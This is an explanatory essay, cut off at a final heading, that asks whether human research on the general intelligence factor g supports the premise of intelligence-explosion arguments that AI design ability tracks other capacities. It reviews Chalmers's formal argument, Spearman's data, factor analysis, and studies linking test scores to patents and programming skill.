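# Does the human general intelligence factor show that design ability tracks other capacities?

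## What does the argument need human intelligence research to show?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use the correlation, r, to measure how closely two measures vary together across a group, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0 the two have no linear relation, and at 1 they rise together in a perfect straight line. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a finding called the positive manifold. Psychologists summarise it with a general factor, g (the next section explains how they find g).

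An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones, until machines far surpass people. Most people who worry or hope about such a process care whether the machines would also excel at science, persuasion, strategy or good judgement. Some arguments for an intelligence explosion therefore need a correlation premise: in the systems that matter, these other capacities rise with the capacity to design AI. Human g appears to support this premise, but whether it does depends on how the premise is defined, which the early statements of the argument left vague.

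The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, this reasoning assumes that the design step can repeat. It also implicitly assumes that skill at designing machines goes with other abilities, such as skill at science. Good's definition guarantees this for the first ultraintelligent machine, but the machines it designs might be better at some things and not others.

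The same issue is clearer in the current form of the argument, which starts from the automation of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines the explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that fits years of advances into months or less. A system that does AI research better than any person does not, by definition, have to be better than a person at anything else.

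Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the prediction of superintelligence beyond human control needs general intelligence, which includes reflection on goals. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, unless there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and obey.

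### The argument without the word "intelligence"

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) first states the argument in terms of intelligence. This version rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He lists several ways the thesis might fail, including that more intelligent systems need not be better designers. In the third section, he avoids the word "intelligence" altogether by replacing it with two capacities.

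He calls one of them G. It is self-amplifying, which means that increases in G go along with proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems that have G. The other, H, is a capacity that people care about and that correlates with G. From here on, G is design capacity, the ability to create AI systems, and H is a target capacity, such as doing science or persuading people. G is not the same as g, which is a factor that summarises test scores across many people rather than something a single system can do.

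In Good's version, intelligence was both G and H. Once the two are separated, we need the correlation premise to infer anything about H from an explosion in G.

Chalmers's example uses programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. He thinks it is not unreasonable to hold that people can create systems that program better than people do, that those systems can create still better programmers, and that programming ability correlates with various reasoning abilities. If so, the reasoning abilities will explode too. He gives no measurements for these claims. The capacities he lists as ones people care about are doing science, doing philosophy, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace, and being happy. Many or most of these do not amplify themselves (a system does not build happier systems just by being happy), so they will explode only to the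 extent that they correlate with a capacity that does. He finds such a correlation more plausible for science than for happiness. He also suggests that a measure of intelligence might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom.

### Strict and loose tracking

A formal passage at the end of that section makes "correlates" precise. A parameter there is a function that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system, and φ stands for whatever property marks out the systems under discussion. G strictly tracks H in φ-systems if and only if, for all φ-systems a and b,

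G(a) > G(b) ⇒ H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

In words, whenever one system exceeds another in G, it exceeds it in H by at least the same ratio. A system with twice the design capacity of another must have at least twice its target capacity. G loosely tracks H in φ-systems if and only if

∀y ∃x ∀a: G(a) > x ⇒ H(a) > y,

where a ranges over φ-systems and at least some of them do exceed x. In words, for any level of H there is a level of G above which every system of the relevant type exceeds that level of H.

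Two invented examples show how strict and loose tracking differ. Suppose first that H is the base-10 logarithm of G. A system with G = 100 then has H = 2, and a system with G = 10,000 has H = 4. Strict tracking fails because a hundredfold gain in design capacity only doubles the target capacity, but loose tracking holds because a large enough G will lift H above any given level. Suppose instead that H = 10 − 10/G. As G goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, H rises from 9 to 9.9 to 9.99 but never reaches 10, so loose tracking fails too. This second example still fits Chalmers's gloss on loose tracking, which is that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. However, his proof uses the definition, which the example doesn't meet.

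The proof uses strict tracking only in its self-amplification premise. Let G′(x) be the highest value of G in any system that x has the capacity to create. If people can create a system with more G than they have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in the systems that descend from it, then each generation can multiply G by at least the same factor. The self-amplification premise could be true while the correlation premise is false, and vice versa.

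The argument needs only loose tracking between G and H. H can lag a long way behind G, and even dip for a while as G rises, but a given increase in H then takes more generations. Chalmers imagines that a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G. If every generation improves G by 10 per cent, a hundredfold increase in G takes 49 generations and a thousandfold increase takes 73. Even loose tracking allows no exceptions, so every system of the relevant type above the threshold must have the target capacity to the required degree.

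A parody helps to separate the self-amplification premise from the correlation premise. *The Singularity: A Reply* repeats an argument that a teacher in a Berkeley audience put to Chalmers. It defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers questions the self-amplification premise here, doubting that a teacher who is 10 per cent better can produce pupils who are 10 per cent better in turn. Even if the explosion happened, it would still be an open question whether the superteachers would also be better surgeons or diplomats than other people. The correlation premise has to answer the corresponding question about AI.

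### Correlation obstacles

Chalmers summarizes his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". "Singularity" is his word for an intelligence explosion, and manifestation means that systems actually use the capacities they have. Any of the three conditions can fail. A correlation obstacle occurs when some capacity amplifies itself but few or none of the capacities that interest people rise with it. For instance, programming ability might explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace stays roughly where it was.

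He has no conclusive argument against such obstacles. He calls the extent to which cognitive capacities correlate "a substantive open question". He suspects that enough of them will correlate to make any explosion interesting, and he expects the most serious obstacles to be those of manifestation, such as people or machines choosing not to build successors.

He also offers two ways to weaken the premise. First, the correlation need only hold across all systems of one type, provided that systems of this type can go on creating others of the same type. Second, G need not track H itself if it tracks H′, the creation capacity, or ability to build systems that have H. For example, a designer with no capacity for happiness might still be able to build happy systems. A later section, on minds built differently from ours, tests both weaker versions.

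Other writers have asked about the link in the opposite direction, from other capacities to design. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), complains that believers in a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at the task. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes a more hopeful argument that a model with uniform capability across domains could improve itself along every dimension it needs, while an uneven model would get stuck wherever it lacked competence. Both points bear on whether design capacity can take off, whereas the correlation premise concerns which other capacities would rise with it if it did.

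### The place of g in Chalmers's case

The argument relies very little on human intelligence research. Chalmers reports that many researchers accept that intelligence exists and can be measured, and that many believe there is a general intelligence, g, at the core of cognitive ability, which correlates with many different capacities. In a footnote, he recommends the intelligence researcher James Flynn for an overview of the debate and of the reasons for believing in such a measure, and the computer scientist Shane Legg for a discussion in the context of machine superintelligence. He cites one doubter, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argues that g is a statistical artifact.

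He then sets out the doubts in the main text. There may be no such thing as intelligence, or it may not be a single thing. There may be a single thing in humans, but the notion may not extend to arbitrary non-human systems. Or general intelligence may correlate with other capacities only in humans. He does not try to refute these doubts, because he moves to G and H to make the argument independent of them. But the doubt about transfer still applies, and he repeats that it is "far from trivial" that measures which correlate with certain capacities within humans will also correlate with them in artificial systems.

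So the premises of the formal argument don't include g or any other finding about people. He appeals to differences between people only when defending self-amplification, where he contrasts what Turing designed with what an average person designs. He supports the correlation premise with judgements of plausibility.

Chalmers's answer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett fits this pattern. Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too anthropocentric. Chalmers answered that an anthropocentric measure would at least capture something humans care about. That is a fair defence of using human standards to pick out H, but it gives no reason to think that H will rise with G.

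### An argument that would rest on g

Someone who wanted firmer support for the correlation premise could turn to the data on human intelligence. Chalmers does not make this argument, so what follows is a reconstruction of how it would have to go.

1. Human cognitive abilities correlate positively with one another.
2. The ability to design AI systems is among the abilities that correlate in this way, and so are the target capacities.
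3. The correlation among people is of the kind that the correlation premise needs.
4. It carries over to artificial systems, including systems whose design capacity lies beyond the human range.
5. Therefore design capacity loosely tracks the target capacities in the AI systems that would descend from us.

The following sections test the four steps that lead to this conclusion. If any step fails, g does not establish the correlation premise. The premise might still be true, and other evidence, such as measurements of AI systems, might support it.

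The positive manifold bears directly only on the claim that human abilities correlate. Psychologists found it in scores on mental tests, which don't include long projects like building an AI system, or tasks like persuading a parliament or judging wisely. Evidence that design ability and the target capacities also fit the pattern has to come from studies of what people with different scores go on to do.

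Correlation therefore differs from tracking in two ways. A correlation r describes a tendency across a group, and its value is the same whichever measure comes first. Loose tracking covers every system above a threshold, and it runs only from G to H. Someone who argues from g has to explain how the correlation supports the tracking claim.

Chalmers himself singles out the step to artificial systems for doubt. The step is long even by his own definitions, because he calls a system superintelligent only if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and no study of people has sampled that range. Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be made in the human image, with vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess what principles the later machines, designed by ultraintelligent machines, would work on.

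## What is g, and how is it found?

The argument from g begins with the claim that human cognitive abilities correlate positively with one another. Psychologists have tested this claim since 1904, and few results in psychology have replicated as often. How far this result supports the correlation premise depends on what a correlation measures and how psychologists derive a single factor from a table of correlations.

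### Correlation and shared variance

Suppose five pupils take two tests. On the first, their scores differ from the average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 points. On the second, the same pupils differ from the average by −1, −2, 1, 0 and 2 points. Those who did well on one test mostly did well on the other, with some exceptions. The formula for the correlation is

r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²),

where x and y are a pupil's deviations from the average on the two tests, and Σ means "add up over all pupils". Here the products xy add up to 8 and each set of squared deviations adds up to 10, so r = 8/10 = 0.8.

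The variance of a set of scores is the average squared deviation, and it measures how much people differ. If we guess that every pupil gets the average score on the second test, our squared errors add up to 10. If we instead multiply each pupil's deviation on the first test by 0.8 and use that as the prediction, the squared errors add up to only 3.6. The first test therefore accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in the second, and 0.64 is 0.8 squared. In general, two measures that correlate at r share r² of their variance. ("Accounts for" means only that one score helps to predict the other, not that it causes it.)

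The share of variance that two sets of marks have in common is r squared, not r. In the first well-known study of this kind, marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, so they shared 45 per cent of their variance. The 0.67 itself means that a boy one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) above average in French will on average be 0.67 standard deviations above average in English. The actual English marks will still scatter around these predictions with about three-quarters of their original spread.

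### Spearman's study of 1904

The French and English marks come from the psychologist Charles Spearman. In *General Intelligence* (1904), he asked whether people who are better at telling similar sensations apart are also more intelligent. Several earlier researchers had found little or no connection, but he suspected that measurement errors and irrelevant differences, such as age, had hidden it.

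Spearman tested the 24 oldest children in a Berkshire village school one at a time. Each child had to judge which of two tones was higher, which of two grey cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. He looked for the smallest difference that the child could judge correctly about eight times out of ten. For intelligence, he used a teacher's ranking of the children's brightness and asked the two oldest children to each rank the others by their common sense outside school. All nine correlations between a sensory test and an intelligence ranking were positive, with an average of 0.38.

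He then went to a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. He used examination results in four subjects, which he adjusted for age, tested the boys' sense of pitch, and obtained a ranking of musical ability. The table gives his correlations. Those for pitch and music come from the 22 boys who were taking music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
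| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, so the table shows the positive manifold. They also form what Spearman called a hierarchy, in which Classics correlates more strongly than French with nearly everything else, French more strongly than English, and so on down to music. He inferred that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw, to different degrees, on one common function. This allows for exceptions, and he noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top in his studies.

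Spearman went further and claimed that what the intelligence measures have in common is identical to what the sensory tests have in common. He first corrected the observed correlations for measurement error. For the village, he divided the average correlation of 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, where 0.55 was the average correlation among the intelligence rankings and 0.25 the average among the sensory tests. He put the result at 1.01, and a similar calculation for the preparatory school gave 1.04, although no real correlation can exceed 1. He averaged these figures with lower ones from another formula and concluded that the true value was 1, but the correction is too unstable with so few children to support this.

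In one of his less successful experiments, pitch discrimination and intelligence correlated at −0.25 among 36 younger village children. After he corrected for measurement error and age, the correlation became +0.41. The sample was too small for us to learn much about pitch, but the change of sign shows that mixing ages in a group can hide or reverse a relation between two abilities.

### Four tests and one factor

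Factor analysis is a family of methods that replaces a table of correlations with a smaller number of underlying variables, called factors. The simplest version has one general factor. It treats each person's score on a test as the sum of two parts, a part that depends on g and a part specific to that test:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + specific part.

All scores are in standard deviations from the average. The number λᵢ is the test's loading, its correlation with the factor. The specific part contains skill particular to that test and luck on the day, and in this model it has no correlation with g or with the specific part of any other test. Two tests can therefore correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

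Take four invented tests, A, B, C and D, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A and B should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The whole table looks like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.56 | | |
| C | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A researcher sees only these six correlations and has to work backwards. The first thing to check is whether one factor is enough. There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs, and for each split we can multiply the two correlations:

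- AB × CD = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- AC × BD = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- AD × BC = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

These are the tetrad products. They are equal because each is the product of the same four loadings, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5. Spearman later used this equality as his test for a single common factor. The products for his own four school subjects are fairly close to equal, at 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47.

We can also recover the loadings. Multiply the correlation of A with B by the correlation of A with C, and divide by the correlation of B with C. The loadings of B and C cancel out, which leaves the square of A's loading:

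0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64.

A's loading is therefore √0.64 = 0.8. The other two pairs, B with D and C with D, also give 0.64. Dividing A's correlations by 0.8 gives the remaining loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

Since a loading is a correlation, its square is the share of the test's variance that g accounts for. In this example the squares are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, which average 0.435, so g accounts for 43.5 per cent of the variance in the four tests. The other 56.5 per cent is specific to single tests. In real test batteries, g usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

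Suppose that C and D are both spatial puzzles and correlate at 0.50 instead of 0.30. The first tetrad product rises to 0.56 × 0.50 = 0.28 while the other two stay at 0.168, so one factor can no longer explain all the correlations. The researcher can keep g, which explains 0.30 of the 0.50 correlation between C and D, and add a spatial factor that explains the other 0.20. Psychologists use the term "group factor" for a factor that only some of the tests share.

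With real data the products never match exactly, so a computer searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table. With several factors, a researcher can "rotate" them into other sets that reproduce the correlations equally well, and some of these sets contain no g. But whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, a researcher can extract a general factor on which every test loads positively, so finding one adds little to the positive manifold. The empirical findings are that the correlations are positive, how large they are, and how well a general factor fits them.

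### Broad and narrow abilities

Psychologists soon found that one factor was not enough for most test batteries, because some pairs of tests correlated far more than their loadings on g could explain. According to *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, these extra correlations occur both between tests that use the same kind of material, such as words, numbers or shapes, and between tests that require the same mental operation, such as memorising, on different material.

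The American psychologist John B. Carroll organised these results in 1993 by reanalysing hundreds of published data sets. They dated from 1925 to 1987 and, as *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* records, came mostly from Europe and the English-speaking world, with a few from countries such as Japan, Argentina and Saudi Arabia. Carroll arranged human abilities in three layers, or strata. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, lists more than 70 narrow abilities in the bottom layer and eight broad ones in the middle. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (using acquired knowledge), memory and processing speed. The top layer is g, which summarises the correlations among the broad abilities.

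The psychologists Raymond Cattell and John Horn worked with similar broad abilities but rejected the top layer, a single factor above them. They did not deny that the broad abilities correlate positively, so the disagreement is about how to describe and explain the correlations. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, supports Carroll with Carroll's previously unpublished analysis of 46 cognitive and achievement tests. McGrew added his own analysis, in which tests load directly on g as well as on a broad factor, and found that Carroll's structure fits better than two prominent rivals.

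The hierarchy matters for the argument about AI because it allows some abilities to be much more closely related than others. Two narrow abilities under the same broad one can correlate across people for reasons that have little to do with g, while two from distant parts of the hierarchy may share only a small part of their variance. Knowing that design ability correlates with g would therefore not tell us how strongly it correlates with persuasion.

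### Other batteries and other countries

A test that loads highly on g in one battery tends to do so in others, which suggests that g does not depend much on the particular tests used. The psychologist Robert Thorndike examined this in 1987 by inserting 17 tests, one at a time, into six different batteries. The tests' g loadings in one battery correlated with their loadings in another at between 0.52 and 0.94, with a median of 0.83.

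*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) compared g factors extracted separately from three test batteries. The batteries were designed by different groups of psychologists and shared none of their 42 tests. The 436 adults who took them were twins who had grown up apart and some of the twins' spouses and relatives. The estimated correlations among the three g factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

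This result is stronger than a similar earlier one, in which other researchers extracted g from the same tests by different methods and found that the scores correlated at 0.930 to 0.999. If many tests all correlate positively, then mathematically almost any two weighted sums of them will correlate highly. Johnson and colleagues point this out, and they avoid the simplest form of this problem by using different tests for each factor.

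The correlations near 1 hold only between the estimated factors, after the statistical model has removed what is specific to each test; people's actual scores on two batteries correlate less. The designers of all three batteries also tried to cover a wide range of abilities, and narrower batteries may not produce nearly the same g. In a later comparison by Johnson and other co-authors, g from a battery of only matrix puzzles correlated with g from the other batteries at 0.79 to 0.96.

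The positive manifold also appears outside the countries where most of the early research was done. For *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019), Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham searched for cognitive test data from non-Western, non-industrialised countries, reasoning that g should be hardest to find there if it were a product of Western culture. Warne gives the totals as 97 samples and 50,103 people in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), an article for the website of RIOT IQ, a test vendor. g appeared in 94 of the 97 samples. In 71, the first analysis produced a single factor. The other 26 produced several factors, and in 23 of these a second analysis found g from the correlations between the factors. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* adds a simple example from Ecuador, where 217 adults took 11 tests and all 55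 correlations between pairs of tests were positive.

Some cross-cultural psychologists object that Western researchers overlook behaviour that other societies regard as intelligent. Warne and Burningham's result does not fully answer them, because it covers only abilities that existing tests measure. It does make it unlikely that the correlations among such tests come from Western schooling or culture alone. Finding g in two populations also does not put them on a common scale. Warne and Burningham warn that their study cannot be used to compare levels of ability across cultures, in a passage reproduced by the web annotation service Hypothesis (2019). Such comparisons require evidence that the tests work the same way in each group.

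### What g does not cover

Half or more of the variance in test scores is unrelated to g. Johnson and colleagues estimate g's share of the variability in mental ability at "perhaps half", based on how strongly the broad abilities load on g. g accounts for less of the variance in individual tests, about 38 per cent on average if we square all 42 loadings and take the mean. Those loadings ranged from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree.

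The rest is partly measurement error, but Johnson and colleagues stress that much of it is not. Tests from different batteries also drew on some of the same abilities apart from g, such as numerical facility and memory span, and these can be measured reliably. A person can therefore be consistently better with numbers than their level of g would suggest.

The tests also leave out some abilities. Johnson and colleagues excluded a test of aesthetic judgement because they considered it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. The twin study had also omitted tests of originality and social perception to save time. These decisions were reasonable for their purposes, but they show that the positive manifold partly reflects what psychologists choose to count as a mental test. An untested ability might correlate with g strongly, weakly or not at all, and we cannot tell which from the 42 tests.

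### Weaker correlations at higher ability

The correlations among tests may also be weaker in more able people. Spearman proposed this in 1927, and psychologists call it Spearman's law of diminishing returns. He had found that 12 tests correlated at 0.47 on average among 78 normal children, but at 0.78 among 22 children then classed as "defective". In 1989, Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found average correlations of about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78 and about 0.4 among those with IQs above 122.

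Comparisons like these can mislead, because correlations shrink in any group whose members are alike. In the four-test example, if we pick a group in which the variance of g is half that of the whole population, the correlation between A and B falls from 0.56 to 0.39, although the tests depend on g exactly as before. Spearman used this point in 1904 to explain why laboratory tests hardly correlated with the grades of students at Columbia University, who had been selected and were therefore more alike than schoolchildren.

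This cannot easily explain Detterman and Daniel's result, because their lowest and highest groups are equally far from the average IQ of 100 and should be about equally uniform. Still, the boundaries between groups are arbitrary. Elliot Tucker-Drob avoided this problem in 2009 by fitting a curve to a representative American sample without dividing it. In his model, g accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in seven abilities among adults with very low IQs, and about 30 per cent among those with very high IQs. A later meta-analysis by Diego Blum and Heinz Holling found a more modest effect, with the average correlation about 0.15 lower in samples whose average IQ was 30 points higher.

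Another possible explanation is that the tests are too easy. If a test has few hard questions, the most able people all score near the maximum. Their scores then stop rising with g even if their ability keeps rising, and a curve like Tucker-Drob's will flatten at the top. The evidence therefore supports the law better as a description of test scores than of minds.

Even so, the law makes it harder to extend human correlations to higher levels of ability. The correlation premise concerns systems with far more design capacity than any person, and among humans the correlations seem to weaken as ability rises. They remain positive in the most able groups that psychologists have studied, but we can't tell from the data whether they would level off or vanish beyond that range.

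### Summary or cause

So far we have treated g as a statistical summary. It reduces a table of correlations to one loading per test and lets us estimate where a person stands relative to others who took the same tests. Such a summary can be accurate and useful for prediction whatever causes the correlations.

Finding g does not show that it is a cause, some property of the brain that makes a person better or worse at everything at once. In 1904 Spearman deliberately left this question aside, and wrote that the tests share a common function "or group of Functions". Science News' *Essence of g* recounts that he later came to think of g as tapping a kind of "mental energy". But the tetrad products in the four-test example would also be equal if each test drew on many small processes that partly overlap, or if abilities strengthened one another as children grew up. A later section examines the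 evidence that might separate these explanations.

A test's loading on g describes how people differ, not how any one mind works. If every test depended on a capacity that everyone had in equal measure, that capacity would produce no differences in scores and would contribute nothing to g.

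## Are people with higher g better designers, and better at the other things we value?

The second step of the argument from g is that design ability and the target capacities belong to the positive manifold. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who tested people when they were young and recorded what they did later.

No large study has measured people's ability to design AI systems. The closest substitutes are patents, technical publications and programming skill, but none is ideal. Getting a patent takes a suitable job as well as ability, and a good programmer may only ever implement other people's designs.

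### Patents among very able children

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 talented Americans since the 1970s. Its researchers found most of them through their scores at age 12 or 13 on the SAT, a US college entrance exam that pupils normally take at about 17. Nearly all of them would have got close to full marks on an ordinary school test, but their SAT scores spread out. The SAT's mathematical and verbal parts both load highly on g, although it is not an IQ test.

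*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) followed up 380 people whose mathematical or verbal score had put them in the top 0.01 per cent for their age. By their mid-thirties, 14.5 per cent held at least one patent, compared with about 1 per cent of all US adults. This comparison somewhat overstates the high scorers' advantage, because three-quarters of them were men, who held patents far more often than the women did (17.8 per cent against 4.3 per cent). But even the women's rate was more than four times that of US adults overall.

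Career choice also makes a large difference. Lubinski and colleagues compared the high scorers with 586 people who in 1992 were students in leading American graduate programmes in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. About ten years later, 26.6 per cent of the former graduate students had patents, compared with 19.0 per cent of the high scorers who had qualified on their mathematical score. Someone already in a technical field is therefore more likely to invent something than a child with a one-in-10,000 test score.

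Differences in ability still matter far above the average. In 2005 Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Benbow compared the top and bottom quarters of a group of 1,975 people who had been in the top 1 per cent in mathematical reasoning before the age of 13. Twenty years later, the top quarter had significantly more patents, more doctorates in mathematics and science, and more tenured posts at leading universities.

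The SAT has no section on spatial ability, which includes imagining how a shape looks after it is rotated. In *Creativity and Technical Innovation*, Kell, Lubinski and colleagues (2013) studied 563 people who had taken spatial tests at 13 and were all in the top 0.5 per cent on the SAT. More than thirty years later, they recorded who had patents and who had published in three classes of refereed journals. The mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.8 per cent of the variance among these outcomes, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.6 per cent. Spatial tests also load on g, but the 7.6 per cent is what they added beyond the mathematical and verbal scores, so technical achievement seems to depend partly on a narrower ability.

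We can't take either percentage as an estimate for people in general, because correlations shrink in selected groups (range restriction). The researchers selected people by their SAT scores and not by their spatial scores, which narrowed the range of SAT scores more. The comparison therefore probably understates how much mathematical and verbal ability contribute relative to spatial ability.

In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) compared the level and tilt of ability among 2,409 people in the top 1 per cent. Level was the sum of a person's mathematical and verbal scores, and tilt was the mathematical score minus the verbal one. Level helped to predict how much people achieved over the next 25 years, while tilt helped to predict the field. People with a mathematical tilt were more likely to obtain patents, and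 those with a verbal tilt were more likely to publish literary works.

This result complicates the argument from g. If two people have the same total score, the one with an inventor's profile is less likely to become a novelist. Perhaps the inventor could have written good novels but preferred engineering. In Chalmers's terms, the inventor would then have the capacity without manifesting it. Counts of patents and books cannot settle this, because they measure only what people did.

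High scores also aren't enough to predict most individual careers. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, followed two cohorts for four decades and counted 681 patents, 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles. Of the participants, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university and 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. Both rates are high by ordinary standards, but more than nine in ten participants had reached neither position.

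### Who becomes an inventor in Finland

Data from Finland avoid the problem of studying only very able people. Most young Finnish men do military service, and all conscripts take a two-hour intelligence test early in their service. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Origins of Inventors*, linked the results to patent records and family background for 352,668 men born between 1961 and 1984. Of these men, 4,754 (1.3 per cent) were named as inventors on an application to the European Patent Office. The main analysis uses the visuospatial part of the test, which resembles the matrix puzzles in many IQ tests, because schooling seems to affect it least.

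Men in the top 5 per cent on this part made up 19 per cent of the inventors. About one in twenty of these men became an inventor, roughly four times the average rate. Aghion and colleagues allowed for the parents' income, occupation and education, and found that being in the top 5 per cent still raised the chance of inventing by 3.5 percentage points compared with men slightly below the middle of the distribution.

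High-scoring men might owe both their scores and their patents to something about their families that these measures miss. Aghion and colleagues checked this by comparing brothers born at most three years apart, who share parents and much of their upbringing. Among the 82,054 men in this sample, scoring in the top 5 per cent raised the chance of inventing by 3.2 percentage points within families, compared with 3.5 points when family was ignored. The result also held for brothers born at most a year apart but not for twins, though very few of the inventors had a twin brother.

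No predictor can account for much of the variance in an outcome as rare as inventing, so the effect looks tiny by this measure. The test score accounts for only 0.8 per cent of the variance in who invents, and the whole model for 1.7 per cent. Even if every inventor had come from the top 5 per cent of scorers, nearly three-quarters of that group would still not be inventors, and being in it would account for only about 26 per cent of the variance.

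We can get a more comparable number by assuming that people's propensity to invent is normally distributed and that those above a threshold become inventors. A correlation of about 0.3 between test score and propensity would then put 19 per cent of inventors in the top 5 per cent of test scores, as in the Finnish data. This rough calculation uses the raw figures, without allowing for family background. It suggests a moderate relation, with test score and propensity sharing about 9 per cent of their variance.

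Aghion and colleagues ran the same analysis for two other professions. The table shows how much variance the visuospatial score accounts for in each case. It also shows how their model predicts the chance of entering the profession would change if every man scored in the top tenth, or if every man had a father with at least a master's degree.

| | Inventor | Medical doctor | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
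| Variance that the score accounts for | 0.8% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| Chance if every man scored in the top tenth | 2.8 times as high | 1.9 times as high | unchanged |
| Chance if every father had a master's degree | 2.2 times as high | 2.9 times as high | 2.9 times as high |

The visuospatial score on the conscript test is the best predictor of invention, but it barely predicts who becomes a lawyer. This is weak evidence against the assumption that whatever goes with design also goes with persuasion, because a visuospatial test is a poor measure of the verbal skills that lawyers need, and becoming a lawyer is a poor measure of being persuasive. When Aghion and colleagues put all three parts of the test into the model for inventors, being in the top 5 per cent added 2.2 points for the visuospatial part, 1.9 for the arithmetic part and 1.5 for the verbal part. So invention goes with high scores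 on all three, as we would expect if g plays a part.

Patents also reflect opportunity. A father with a PhD raised a man's chance of inventing by 2.75 points, nearly as much as a score in the top 5 per cent did. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 1.45 million Finns, used distance to the nearest university to separate the effect of parents' education from other family differences. It found a large causal effect, which became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the early 1970s. Some people who could have invented things evidently never got the chance. Patents are therefore a noisy measure of the capacity to invent, and the correlation between test scores and the capacity itself may be higher than 0.3.

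### Programming

Programming is closer to AI design than most inventions are, but studies of it are much smaller. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (2020), Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues taught Python to 36 people in ten 45-minute sessions. Beforehand, they measured fluid reasoning, working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and use it), numeracy, aptitude for foreign languages and electrical activity in the brain. Afterwards, they measured how fast each person had learned, how accurately they programmed and how much they knew about Python.

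Across the three outcomes, fluid reasoning and working memory explained 34 per cent of the variance, language aptitude 17 per cent and numeracy only 2 per cent. A single test that explained 34 per cent would have a correlation of 0.58 with the outcome. But the study had 36 participants, so the margin of error around such a correlation would run from about 0.3 to almost 0.8, and fitting several predictors to so few people tends to inflate the share of variance explained. The study also covers only beginners in their first hours of learning.

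In 1980, Frank Schmidt, Ilene Gast-Rosenberg and John Hunter combined earlier studies of the Programmer Aptitude Test and estimated that its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with working programmers' job performance. Employers used the test for hiring, and it consisted of number series, figure analogies and arithmetic problems, much like an IQ test. The estimate is probably too high, because it includes a large correction for range restriction of a kind that other researchers now dispute.

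Experience matters as well. In 2011 Gunnar Bergersen and Jan-Eric Gustafsson gave 65 professional developers two days of programming tasks. Developers with better working memory were more skilled, but mainly because they knew more about programming. This fits the idea that general ability helps people acquire expertise, which then mostly determines how well they perform. None of these studies tested whether people could design a large system or think of a new kind of program.

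### Creative thinking and creative achievement

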